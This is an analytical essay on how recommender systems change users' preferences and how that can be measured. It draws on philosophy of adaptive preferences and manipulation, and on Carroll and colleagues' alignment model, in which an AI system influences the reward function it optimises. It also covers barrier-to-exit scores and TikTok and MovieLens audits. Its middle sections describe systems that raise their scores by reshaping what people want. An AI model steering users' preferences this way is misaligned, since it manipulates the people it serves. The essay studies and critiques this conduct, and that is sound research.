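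*In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Donald Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, depending on how the person who holds them appraises them. Someone who moves to a village without a cinema and comes to love walking has adapted sensibly. This defence is less convincing for a feed that has stopped showing documentaries, because the company could bring them back tomorrow. The viewer's contentment may be reasonable, but the company can't use it to justify having removed them.

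### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar don't think manipulation has to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin agree, writing that people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works.

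An openly disclosed engagement feed shows the difference. Suppose an app's makers put a notice above a viewer's feed telling her that the system picks whatever will keep her watching. They add that it will show her more clips that end on an unanswered question after eleven at night, because she finds it hard to stop after such clips when it is late. She reads and understands the notice, and she is still watching at one in the morning.

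The company has openly exploited a weakness, so by Susser and colleagues' definition it hasn't manipulated her. They could reply that the influence is still hidden in practice, since she isn't thinking about the notice at one in the morning. But if an influence counts as hidden whenever someone isn't thinking about it, very little influence is open, and the two views become hard to tell apart.

If manipulation need not be hidden, the company could still be manipulating people despite the notice. The screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggested that knowing about a habit may give people only limited protection. Ashton and Franklin add that manipulators act without their target's permission, and a viewer who agrees to use an app hasn't necessarily agreed to let it keep her awake.

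But if manipulation doesn't have to be secret, something else must distinguish it from other kinds of influence. A bakery that lets the smell of fresh bread drift into the street also openly exploits a weakness, and few people would call that manipulation. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the influencer wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether the method helps the other person see a good reason for it. The bakery's smell is at least a sign that there is fresh bread. The feed's designers select clips that keep her watching, whether or not she has any reason to. On this account the disclosed feed is manipulative, but so are many advertisements and probably most rankings based purely on engagement.

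All of these views support requiring disclosure, since it lets people leave, complain or set limits. But disclosure is a poor defence for a company that keeps exploiting a weakness it has disclosed. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that the objection to manipulation is stronger when applied to the structure of society than to single interactions. If they are right, a company could do nothing wrong in any single recommendation and still have more influence over people's tastes than anyone should have.

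### The earlier self and the later self

Now suppose nothing is wrong with the process. A viewer signs up for a month of gossip out of curiosity, knowing that it might change her preferences. She valued documentaries more than gossip before the month and values gossip more after it, so her earlier and later selves disagree about whether the month was well spent.

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with bigger changes. L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes two kinds of transformative experience. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences or how she experiences being herself (Paul, quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*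 gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both.

Such experiences are a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, under which people should pick the option they most prefer. Someone deciding whether to become a parent doesn't know what parenthood will be like for her, and her preferences may change once she finds out. Paul answers that people can choose an experience partly to discover what it is like and who they will become. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul finds this kind of revelation even in choices that lead to hardship.

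Acquiring a taste for gossip is closer to what the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) called drifting than to having a child, because it rarely changes anyone's life and nobody decides on it in the same way. A person who drifts takes many small steps and realises only afterwards that they added up to a big decision. Paul's answer doesn't help her, because she never chose to find out who she would become.

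One option is to let the later self judge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging, propose that a nudge is legitimate if the people it influences would consider themselves better off afterwards. But Paul and Sunstein point out in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) that after a transformative choice people may be happy whichever option they chose, so the test doesn't favour either one.

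The test can also give the wrong answer. Pettigrew, adapting an example from Elizabeth Harman, imagines Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid this risk. If she conceived now, she would come to love that particular child and be glad she hadn't waited, but this is a bad reason not to wait.

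Letting the earlier self judge every change would rule out most kinds of growth. But people do side with the earlier self in cases of temptation. In an example from Pettigrew's 2021 paper, someone at 1pm wants to spend five minutes on social media. Five minutes later they want to stay for thirty, and by 1:31pm they wish they had stayed for five. The wish to stay was brief and depended on being logged in, so it seems to carry less weight than the preference they held before and after. Adopting a child is different because the new preferences last.

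As a rough guide for designers, a craving that disappears when a viewer closes the app should count for less in her recommendations than a taste that survives a month away from it. This doesn't help designers judge lasting changes. Asking which tastes she would prefer to have doesn't help either because, as Pettigrew notes, second-order preferences often change along with ordinary ones.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

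Pettigrew proposes that a person making a decision acts on behalf of all her selves, past, present and future. Each self assigns a value to every possible life. She should give each self a weight, multiply the values by the weights and add up the results, much as a group might combine its members' views.

In a made-up example, two parents each give their present self three times the weight of their future self, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

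| Case and option | Value to the present self | Value to the self who results | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent: adopt | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| Happy parent: stay child-free | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent: adopt | 128 | 12 | 99 |
| Unhappy parent: stay child-free | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The happy parent would slightly rather stay child-free beforehand, but would value parenthood so highly afterwards that adopting comes out ahead. The unhappy parent prefers adopting both beforehand, by 128 to 120, and afterwards, by 12 to 8. A rule that both selves must approve would therefore allow the nudge, even though this person would value the resulting life at only 12 and the weighted values rule it out.

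Pettigrew concludes that a nudge is legitimate only if a person's weighted preferences favour it both before and after the nudge. People have some freedom in how much weight they give their different selves. They may give less to a future self they don't recognise themselves in, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent, but they should normally give some weight to every other self.

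Finding out what the weights are is difficult, because people seldom talk about them and many have never thought about them. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what people say and from their past choices, but accepts that such knowledge is "hard to come by".

### Eight goals for a system that can change people

A recommender's designers face the same problem when they decide what the system should maximise. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and four colleagues (2024) set it out mathematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward function gives every action a score. Here there is a family of them, written

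R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the state of the world, a is the system's action, s′ is the state that follows and θ is the person's state of mind. Different states of mind can give the same action different scores, and the action can change θ as well as s. To add up a total, the designer has to choose which θ judges each step.

A small example shows how much depends on this choice. A viewer with taste A values an evening of documentaries at 3 and an evening of gossip at 1, while with taste B she values them at 0 and 5. She starts with taste A, but one evening of gossip gives her taste B permanently. If the system does nothing, she goes on watching documentaries. The table compares ten evenings of documentaries with ten evenings of gossip under the eight goals that Carroll and colleagues consider.

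| Goal | Whose values count | Documentaries | Gossip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The taste she has each evening | 30 | 46 | Gossip |
| Final reward | The taste she ends up with | 30 | 50 | Gossip |
| Initial reward | The taste she started with | 30 | 10 | Documentaries |
| Natural shifts reward | The taste she would have had without the system's influence | 30 | 10 | Documentaries |
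| Constrained real-time reward | Her taste each evening, but the system may not alter how it develops | 30 | Not allowed | Documentaries |
| Myopic reward | Her taste now, ignoring later evenings | 3 | 1 | Documentaries |
| Privileged reward | A taste the designer considers correct | 30 for A, 0 for B | 10 for A, 50 for B | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every taste she could come to have | 30 for A, 0 for B | 10 for A, 50 for B | Documentaries, because A would lose by a switch |

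Turning her into a gossip fan is a success if each evening is judged by how much she enjoys it at the time. She has one poor evening, worth 1, followed by nine worth 5 each, and the change raises her total enjoyment if the plan covers at least three evenings. Her later self approves even more strongly, and would do so even after a single evening. Her earlier self sees ten evenings worth 1 each that could have been worth 3 each.

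Carroll and colleagues find a flaw in each goal. They consider real-time reward the closest to how recommenders trained by reinforcement learning work, but it assumes that a person's scores are comparable before and after their preferences change. In their example, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence puts the person into a state of mind where those scores are 25 and 20. The person would rather be left alone in both states, but the system keeps influencing them because the scores are higher in the second.

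A system that optimized initial reward would hold the viewer to whichever taste she started with. It could also push people into lives they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that served his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and, once he had come to dislike being one, much like Pettigrew's unhappy parent, would keep encouraging him.

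Myopic reward works in the table only because gossip is worth less to her on the first evening. Clickbait is worth more at first and disappoints people later, so a short-sighted system will serve it, while one that plans ahead may learn not to. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues show that, under simplified conditions, a system that picks each video for its predicted effect on the length of the whole session, and is repeatedly retrained on the results, ends up behaving like one that plans ahead.

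### The same numbers, opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues use two stories to argue that it may be impossible for any of these goals, or even a better formula, to give the right answer in every case.

Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see them all the time. Diana is tired, scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it did, she would feel energetic and want it to nudge her whenever she was tired in future.

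Most people would probably side with Bob's earlier self and Diana's later one, though some would call the trainer paternalistic. But Carroll and colleagues give both stories the same options, values and rules for how the person changes, so a formula that uses only this information has to treat Bob and Diana alike.

A critic could reply that the model omits what makes the stories different, and that designers should add it. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts. Some of the missing facts are about how each person changed. Bob changes because conspiracy theories give him false beliefs, whereas Diana changes because she has exercised and feels better for it. The choice of standpoint therefore seems to depend partly on how the change came about, so a designer can't make that choice by comparing scores.

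Pettigrew's weights have a similar limitation. Over the ten evenings, the viewer's earlier self values the gossip option at 10 and her later self values it at 50. If the earlier self gets a weight of 3/4 and the later self 1/4, gossip scores 20 and loses to documentaries, which score 30. With equal weights, the two options tie. But if the system could make her later self value gossip at more than 9 an evening, gossip would win even with the 3/4 and 1/4 weights. The test therefore becomes easier to pass the more a system can make people love what it serves. That may be right for parents and children, but it would give a company a worrying incentive to make those preferences more intense.

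### Giving every self a veto

The last goal in the table is the most cautious. Carroll and colleagues call a way of acting unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(acting this way) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by a person in state of mind θ. Every self the person could become has to do at least as well as if the system had done nothing. Among the options that pass, the system has to choose one that it can't improve for any self without making another worse off. Carroll and colleagues describe the rule as a generalisation of asking people both before and after a nudge.

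The rule bars the switch to gossip, since taste A would lose 20 points over the ten evenings. It would bar even one evening of gossip, which would lower taste A's score by 2 points.

It does allow some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. A system could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In the same way, a recommender could replace dull documentaries with better ones, because the change would be an improvement by taste A and no worse by taste B, which rates all documentaries at 0.

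Such agreement is rare, so the rule often permits only inaction. Even a tiny loss to one self outweighs any gain to the others. The selves with a veto include those the system could turn the viewer into but never will, so a system with more ways of changing people faces more vetoes. Suppose doing nothing would leave her with a chronological feed that is half gossip, which is too little to change her taste. She would like more documentaries. But the system could make her a gossip fan if it tried, and because that possible self would object to the change, the gossip would stay in her feed.

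A defender can accept this result. Carroll and colleagues say that if no action a system can take is unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it. That is reasonable for a therapy chatbot that might reshape someone's personality, but it seems excessive for a video feed. "Doing nothing" is also as hard to define for a feed as any other neutral baseline.

Designers could instead remove some of the vetoes. Pettigrew lets people ignore selves they find morally abhorrent, and a designer could also ignore selves that only manipulation could produce. In the chronological feed example, the imaginary gossip fan would then have no say. This makes the rule much more practical, but someone has to decide which influences count as manipulation, a judgment Carroll and colleagues hoped to avoid.

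Another reply is to count people's preferences about changing. The scores in the example cover only evenings of television, not whether the viewer would like to become a gossip fan. If she valued that change at 20 points or more, her earlier self would no longer object. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to allow such preferences. Like adding to the list of safe shifts, this would help only with changes that people had hoped for in advance.

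Carroll and colleagues see no way to avoid choosing between too much caution and some undesirable influence. But they find it encouraging that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Who holds the power to decide

A friend's misjudgement affects one person, who can argue back. Pettigrew thinks the position of whoever does the influencing matters in itself. A government that nudges someone into parenthood may not violate their autonomy, but it would be shaping its citizens' goals, which Pettigrew compares to party propaganda in schools. The same objection applies to any actor with great power over people's lives. A large platform arguably has such power, and its users can't vote it out.

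Pettigrew makes an exception where people haven't yet formed a view and the influencer steers them only toward ends they would choose themselves if they thought about it. To predict those choices, a government would usually have to rely on statistics about what similar people chose. Some critics object that this treats people as if their characteristics determined their ends. Pettigrew isn't persuaded, because nearly everyone would choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain, yet they are all free to choose otherwise.

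A company has an incentive to interpret such statistics in its own favour, so the exception would be easy to abuse. It also needs them less than a government does, because it is already in contact with each user. If a viewer agrees to a trial month of gossip or documentaries, the company can wait a few weeks after the month ends, so that the effect of the feed has had time to fade, and then ask her whether she regrets it.

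## Barrier-to-exit: measuring the effort of showing a changed preference

If a viewer says after her trial month that she regrets the gossip, the company can restore her old feed. But most changes of mind happen without anyone asking about them. The viewer loses interest, and how soon her feed changes depends on what she does to show it. The usual tests of recommenders don't measure how much she has to do.

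A typical test hides part of the recorded behaviour, has the system predict it from the rest and counts the errors. A system can therefore score well by matching recorded behaviour that no longer reflects a person's preferences. For example, the viewer who had come to like gossip and documentaries equally still had a feed that was 80% gossip. A system that predicted 80% of her clicks would go to gossip would look perfectly accurate, although it had missed the change.

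Rakova and Chowdhury concluded that the standard accuracy measures ignore changing preferences. These measures cover how close predicted ratings come to real ones, how well a system separates good items from bad ones, and how well it ranks them. Researchers have also estimated a "magic barrier", the lowest error an ideal recommender could reach given that people rate the same item differently on different occasions. That estimate treats the inconsistency as noise, but some of it may come from people changing their minds.

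An average can also hide errors where they matter most. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied MovieLens, a non-commercial film-recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. For pairs of films from a member's top hundred recommendations, the site's predictions of which film the member would later rate higher were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 70% for members' own predictions.

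Rakova and Chowdhury proposed barrier-to-exit to measure what these tests miss.

### From ratings to a score

The calculation begins with a user's revealed preference for one category, such as violent films, during one period:

c = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₙrₙ

Here r₁ is the user's rating of the first film she rated in that period, m₁ is how relevant the category is to that film, and n is the number of films she rated. Suppose she gives 4 stars to a film where violence has a relevance of 0.9, 3 stars to one where it has 0.5, and 5 stars to one where it has 0.1. Her revealed preference for violence is 3.6 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5.6.

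This number goes up and down from one period to the next, so Rakova and Chowdhury set two thresholds to separate large movements from ordinary ones. For each category, they take the values of c over a recent stretch of time and calculate

upper threshold = mean + 2 × standard deviation

lower threshold = mean − 2 × standard deviation

They then average the upper thresholds across all categories, and do the same with the lower ones. A user leaves a category when her revealed preference for it rises above the upper average and later falls below the lower one. Her barrier-to-exit is the sum of the values in between:

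barrier-to-exit = Σ c, over the periods between the two crossings

If a user leaves the same category several times, the category's score is the average over those exits. Averaging across categories gives a score for the whole recommender. Rakova and Chowdhury suggest that a recommender with a lower score lets people change more easily.

In a made-up example, the thresholds stay fixed at 10 and 2, and three viewers lose interest in gossip.

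| Revealed preference, period by period | Values between the crossings | Barrier-to-exit | Sum including the crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, 7, 5, 4, 1 | 8, 7, 5, 4 | 24 | 37 |
| 12, 6, 1 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| 12, 1 | none | no score | 13 |

The last column is needed because the original paper is inconsistent. Its condition covers only the values between the thresholds, but its sum also includes the values at both crossings. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, counts only the values in between and points out that a direct jump then has no score. The choice also affects comparisons, since the slowest viewer's barrier is four times that of the viewer with one intermediate value under Rystrøm's reading, but only about twice as high if the crossings count.

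### One MovieLens user

Rakova and Chowdhury demonstrated the measure on GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003), which contains a million ratings of 4,000 films by 6,000 people. They plotted the barrier-to-exit of one person, user 3841, for each of 16 categories. The categories were tags that members attach to films, including "satire", "dystopia", "time travel" and "animation".

The plots show that anyone with a history of ratings can calculate barrier-to-exit, but they don't show that user 3841 had trouble changing, because the site's recommendation lists weren't public and nobody asked the user. Rakova and Chowdhury acknowledge the missing lists and add that a full analysis would require playing out the same history in counterfactual worlds. They also say that the measure suits individual users and doesn't generalise easily across many.

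MovieLens ratings are also hard to use as a record of changing taste because many users enter them all within a few days. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, examined 24,812 people who had joined and finished rating between 2015 and 2018. About 49% had entered all their ratings within a single day, and nearly 86% within five days. Most were rating films they had watched over many years, in an order that depended heavily on which films the site listed for them.

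A fall in someone's score for violence may therefore mean that the site started listing comedies later in the same sitting. The demonstration used older data from an earlier version of the site, so the percentages may not hold for newer data. But a researcher who wants to treat a MovieLens history as evidence of changing taste would first have to check that it covers more than a few sittings.

### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

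Rystrøm applied the measure on a much larger scale to test a prediction from Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Zuboff argues that technology companies profit from predicting people's behaviour, and that the surest way to predict it is to shape it. If Amazon had followed this incentive, it should have become harder over time for its customers to change their preferences.

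The data consisted of about 51 million book ratings that some 15 million people gave between 1998 and 2018. Amazon's categories come without relevance scores, so Rystrøm estimated the scores from how often categories appear together. For example, a thriller counts as fairly relevant to horror if many books belong to both categories. Rystrøm then added up each reader's revealed preferences by quarter and calculated a barrier-to-exit wherever a preference had fallen from above the upper threshold to below the lower one.

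Only about 51,000 readers qualified, roughly one in 300 of the people in the data. They came from the 350,000 or so who had made more than 20 ratings, and each had at least one measurable exit. They supplied 84,806 scores in 330 categories. Rystrøm fitted a statistical model to the logarithm of these scores, allowing for differences between readers and between categories, and for the number of ratings each reader made during the exit.

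Barrier-to-exit rose by 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over twenty years. The estimate stayed the same when Rystrøm removed the categories that fitted the model worst. An alternative model gave faster growth, but it fitted so poorly that Rystrøm drew no conclusions from it.

Rystrøm says the study offers no "smoking gun". Amazon's system probably learns mainly from what people browse and buy, with ratings only a small part of its data. People also rate books partly to help other customers, whereas MovieLens members rate films to get recommendations. The early years contain few exits, so those few strongly influence the trend. The results apply only to very active reviewers, who may differ from everyone else.

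Most of the 51,000 readers had only one measurable exit, so the trend comes largely from comparing people who left a category around 2000 with different people who left one around 2015. The later group's barrier-to-exit scores may have been higher for other reasons. For example, if reviewers had become more generous, giving 4.4 stars where they once gave 4, the scores would have risen by 10% with no change in the recommender. The study also had no comparison group of readers who chose books without recommendations, so it can't show that Amazon's system caused the increase.

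### What the score leaves out

The most serious problem is that the formula contains ratings but no recommendations, so it can't distinguish a person who changes her mind slowly from a system that responds slowly. Suppose two viewers produce the series with a score of 24. One loses interest gradually, and her feed changes at the same pace. The other loses interest almost at once, but her feed stays full of gossip and she keeps opening some of it out of habit.

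| Period | Revealed preference of both viewers | Interest of the viewer who changes gradually | Interest of the viewer who changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both viewers have the same score, but only the one who changed at once faced a barrier. If she had refused to open any gossip from the second period on, her revealed preference would have dropped immediately to its lowest level and she would have had no score, even if gossip still filled her feed.

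The formula also leaves out much of what people would call effort. Skipping a clip adds nothing to the sum, while a bad rating increases it because even one star is a positive number. Someone who gives one star to each of ten fully relevant gossip programmes has a revealed preference of 10 for gossip, the same as someone who gives five stars to two of them. A viewer who keeps giving gossip low ratings can therefore look like a fan who is reluctant to leave the category.

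For the same reason, the score grows with activity. In Rystrøm's model, doubling the number of ratings during an exit is associated with a score about 53% higher (2^0.613 ≈ 1.53), a bigger difference than twenty years of growth in the score. Rystrøm adjusted for activity, but a company that compared its users' scores without doing so would largely be measuring who rates most. Revealed preference can likewise fall because a viewer was on holiday and rated very little of anything.

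The average score can also rise when leaving becomes easier, because the easiest exits drop out of the data. Suppose half of the readers who give up thrillers score 6 and the other half score 24, for an average of 15. If Amazon then improves its system so that the readers who scored 6 can leave in a single step, they no longer have a score, and the average rises to 24. Readers who never manage to leave have no score either, so the measure would not detect a system that nobody could escape.

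The measure can also miss exits because of how its thresholds are set. The worked example fixed them at 10 and 2, but if they were calculated from the six values 12, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 1 alone, they would be about 13 and −0.7. The series would cross neither, and since revealed preference can't be negative, no later value could fall below the lower one. A large change of taste moves the thresholds further apart, which makes the change harder to detect. In practice the thresholds depend on the length of the window and on the average across categories, so this won't happen every time. But averaging across categories can also hide changes. A viewer's favourite category may stay above both thresholds for years while a minor interest stays below both, and a real change in either could go unrecorded.

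Barrier-to-exit measures only the effort of moving away from an interest. It doesn't measure whether the system responds to a small, new interest, which matters to a viewer who wants to acquire a taste for documentaries.

### Data that would repair it

Measuring a barrier properly would require knowing when a user's preference changed, what the system showed her afterwards, and what it would have shown someone without her old taste. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) uses the term "counterfactual metrics" for measures of how much a user's recommendations would have changed if she had behaved differently.

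With this information, barrier-to-exit could be the number of actions a user takes after changing her mind until her feed matches that of a comparable person who never had the taste. Suppose gossip makes up 30% of the viewer's feed when she loses interest in it, and 5% of the comparable user's feed. If gossip falls to 12% of her feed after she has rejected 20 clips and to 5% after she has rejected 40, her barrier is 40 rejections. Unlike the original score, this count would not depend on how gradually she made her decision, because it would start only once she had made it.

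MovieLens has since released some of the missing data. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) provides complete logs of the recommendations that a group of members saw, along with their ratings. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the site also asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. A researcher could use these answers to check whether someone's expected ratings for horror films fell before horror disappeared from her recommendations, and if so, how long before.

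Such answers contain information that behaviour doesn't. Chen and colleagues compared 551 of them with the ratings the same members gave at least a day later. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the team trained. Members' earlier expectations about other films couldn't replace a new answer about the film in question, so a platform would have to keep asking.

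However, members ignored 98.8% of the 3 million prompts. The 551 answers came from 277 people, or about two films each, which is enough to compare forecasts but not to follow anyone's taste over time. The trained recommenders did about as well as members at ranking the members' own films, so behaviour can still be some guide to preferences when a system has plenty of data on it.

Written instructions could make it easier to date a change in preference. In October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that let people describe in their own words what they want to see. If a viewer writes on 3 March that she has had enough of gossip, a researcher can start counting from that date. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) proposes testing over time whether a topic the user has excluded comes back before the agreed date, and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often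 than a suitable baseline.

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing stories about the illness. The reader's interest was real but has ended, and only the reader knows when. Trattner wants platforms to treat an explicit request to remove a topic as binding until the user reverses it, instead of weighing it against later clicks. A single instruction would then be enough to leave a topic, and if the user had to do more, the control would have failed.

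### Measuring exits on TikTok

Rystrøm's study seems to be the only large one to use the original formula. Two later investigations of TikTok used other measures of how hard it is to get rid of a topic, and both included what the app showed.

The audit by Kaplan and colleagues used automated accounts, so the researchers knew when each account's "interests" changed because they controlled the change. Each account searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it and then scrolled through 200 more in its feed, watching those on the topic. When the topic was cooking, cooking videos made up 44.5% of those 200, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Copies of the account then rejected the topic for another 200 videos, while unpersonalised accounts ran alongside for comparison.

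As the section on user controls reported, pressing "Not Interested" removed far more cooking videos than skipping did. A version of barrier-to-exit based on viewing would have got this backwards. For accounts that skipped every cooking video, measured interest in cooking would have dropped to zero at once, so they would have received no score. Accounts that pressed the button watched each video first, so they would have appeared to have a lingering interest in cooking.

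Kaplan and colleagues point out that their accounts gave up one topic without taking up another. A real viewer who starts watching documentaries gives the system something to recommend instead of gossip, and may leave the gossip behind sooner.

The Washington Post instead studied real people, using viewing histories shared by nearly 900 American TikTok users and covering 14.8 million videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the analysis, *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025). For each video on a topic, the Post compared the number of videos on that topic in the user's previous 50 videos with the number in the next 50. It averaged the difference separately for videos that people had watched almost to the end and for those they had skipped.

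The ratio of the two effects is the number of skips needed to undo one viewing. For example, if watching a video added 0.44 videos on the topic to the next 50 and skipping one removed 0.2, it would take 2.2 skips. The Post's figure was 2.2 for mental health and 1.3 for cats and politics.

The Post's method comes closer to measuring effort than adding up ratings does, and it covers people who never rate anything. But the Post didn't control what people watched. Someone who watches a video about anxiety to the end may also be searching for the subject or following people who post about it, and the app would respond to that too. The histories also don't show which users wanted to leave. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how its recommendations work.

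Amy Russell, one participant, had learned from TikTok videos that she might have ADHD, and a doctor later confirmed it. She was grateful for the videos but could no longer get them out of her feed, where about one video in 11 concerned mental health. She would have liked 10 to 20% of her feed to be cat videos, perhaps even 30%, but those disappeared quickly. For her, the barrier was too high for mental health videos and too low for cat videos, so lowering it for every topic would have solved only the first problem.

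## Measuring how much control a user has

Barrier-to-exit and the TikTok studies use past behavior by people or automated accounts. An auditor with access to a recommender can also calculate what it would recommend if a user acted differently. If no ratings she could give would put a certain documentary in her feed, she has no control over whether it appears there.

In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) turned this idea into a set of measures. They worked out which recommendations a user could get at all, even by drastically changing their behaviour, rather than predicting what users will probably do.

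### Reachability, recourse, availability and difficulty

Dean and colleagues define four terms:

- Reachability: a user can reach an item if some permitted change to her ratings would make the system recommend it.
- Recourse: the percentage of the items she hasn't seen that she can reach.
- Availability: the percentage of all items that at least one user can reach.
- Difficulty: the average cost of reaching an item, over all the items she can reach.

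The interface determines which changes a user can make. With "history edits", she can change any rating she has already given. With "reactions", her old ratings stay fixed and she can rate only the items the system has just recommended. The difficulty of a history edit is measured by how much she changes her old ratings, and that of a reaction by the gap between her rating and the one the system predicted.

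Suppose a viewer could reach six of the ten films she hasn't seen. Her recourse is 60%. If three of the six require a change of one star and the other three a change of three stars, the difficulty is the average, 2.

### Why some items can never come first

Dean and colleagues analysed recommenders that describe each user and each item with a list of numbers. These recommenders score an item by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the item's corresponding number and adding up the results, which is also how Carroll and colleagues' model valued items. When a user changes her ratings, her numbers change but the items' numbers stay the same.

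Here is a made-up system with four videos and two numbers for each. It shows only the video with the highest score.

| Video | Its numbers | Score for a viewer at (3, 1) | Score for a viewer at (1, 1) | Score for a viewer at (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 | 3 |
| D | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Video D never wins, even for the viewer at (1, 1), whose numbers point in exactly the same direction as D's. Its numbers are a weighted average of the others:

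(0.2, 0.2) = 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, −1)

Because scores come from multiplying and adding, D's score is always a weighted average of the other three scores, with the same weights for every viewer. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so D can at best tie for the top score, and it does so only for a viewer at (0, 0).

On a graph, A, B and C are the corners of a triangle and D lies inside it. The triangle is the convex hull of the four points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Dean and colleagues proved that when a system of this kind shows one item at a time, the available items are exactly those at the corners of the hull. Here, A, B and C are available and D is not, so availability is 75%.

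The result depends on a few conditions. If the system showed two videos, a viewer at (3, −1) would get D in second place, with a score of 0.4 against 3 for A and negative scores for the others. If the system never repeated a video, D could also come first once she had watched A. Many models also add a bonus to the score of items that people generally rate highly. If D had a bonus of 0.5 and the others had none, D would score 0.62 for a viewer at (0.3, 0.3), while A and B would each score 0.3. An item inside the hull can therefore appear if it is popular enough, which leaves obscure items at a disadvantage.

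A user may also be unable to reach an item that other people can. Suppose a viewer can change only one rating, and doing so changes only the first of her two numbers, so she is always at (x, 0). She gets A if x is positive and C if it is negative, but never B. Dean and colleagues show that she could reach every available item if she could freely change her ratings of as many sufficiently different films as the model has numbers per film. Two films would be enough here, but a model with 512 numbers per film could require 512.

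### Results from ten million film ratings

Dean and colleagues tested these ideas on a MovieLens dataset with about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. They trained models of various sizes, using between 16 and 512 numbers to describe each film.

In the smallest model, only about 60% of films were available to users who had rated fewer than 100, compared with about 99% in models with 256 or 512 numbers. The method can underestimate availability because it checks only one imaginary user for each film, whose numbers are identical to the film's. Some of the remaining 40% may have been available to other users. The films that failed the check had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than the rest. If a system never recommends such films, they will collect fewer new ratings, which could make them even harder to reach.

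The researchers then estimated recourse for 100 randomly chosen users, counting only the 1,000 films with the most ratings. Larger models gave more recourse to people with long histories who could edit all their ratings, but smaller models gave more when people could only react to five new films. So a bigger model can make more of the catalogue available but give less control to someone who only responds to her feed.

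Five randomly chosen films gave users slightly more recourse than the five with the highest predicted ratings, at every model size. One likely reason is that top picks resemble one another, so rating them moves a user in fewer directions. Users could also reach a test film more easily by reacting to 20 random films than by reacting to their top 20. A feed with a few items from outside a viewer's usual tastes would therefore give her more ways to steer it, even if she disliked most of them.

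These estimates are generous, because films with many ratings are easier to reach and the calculation let people give ratings such as 3.27 stars. They also cover only the model that scores films, not candidate generation, which may combine several sources. *FunnelAudit* (2026) examined a film recommender that left *Mary Poppins* out of a top ten. Switching off one of the system's sources brought the film back only when the auditors had made another change first. A test of the scoring model alone would miss this kind of exclusion.

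### From possible to probable

Many recommenders include some randomness, so an item may have a small chance of appearing whatever the user does. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no definition with a probability. Their main measure is the highest chance of being shown an item that a user could achieve through her ratings. They assume that the system picks item i with probability

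e^(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βsⱼ)

where sᵢ is the item's score and the sum covers all the candidates. As in Carroll and colleagues' formula for users' choices, a higher β means less randomness, and at 0 the pick is entirely random.

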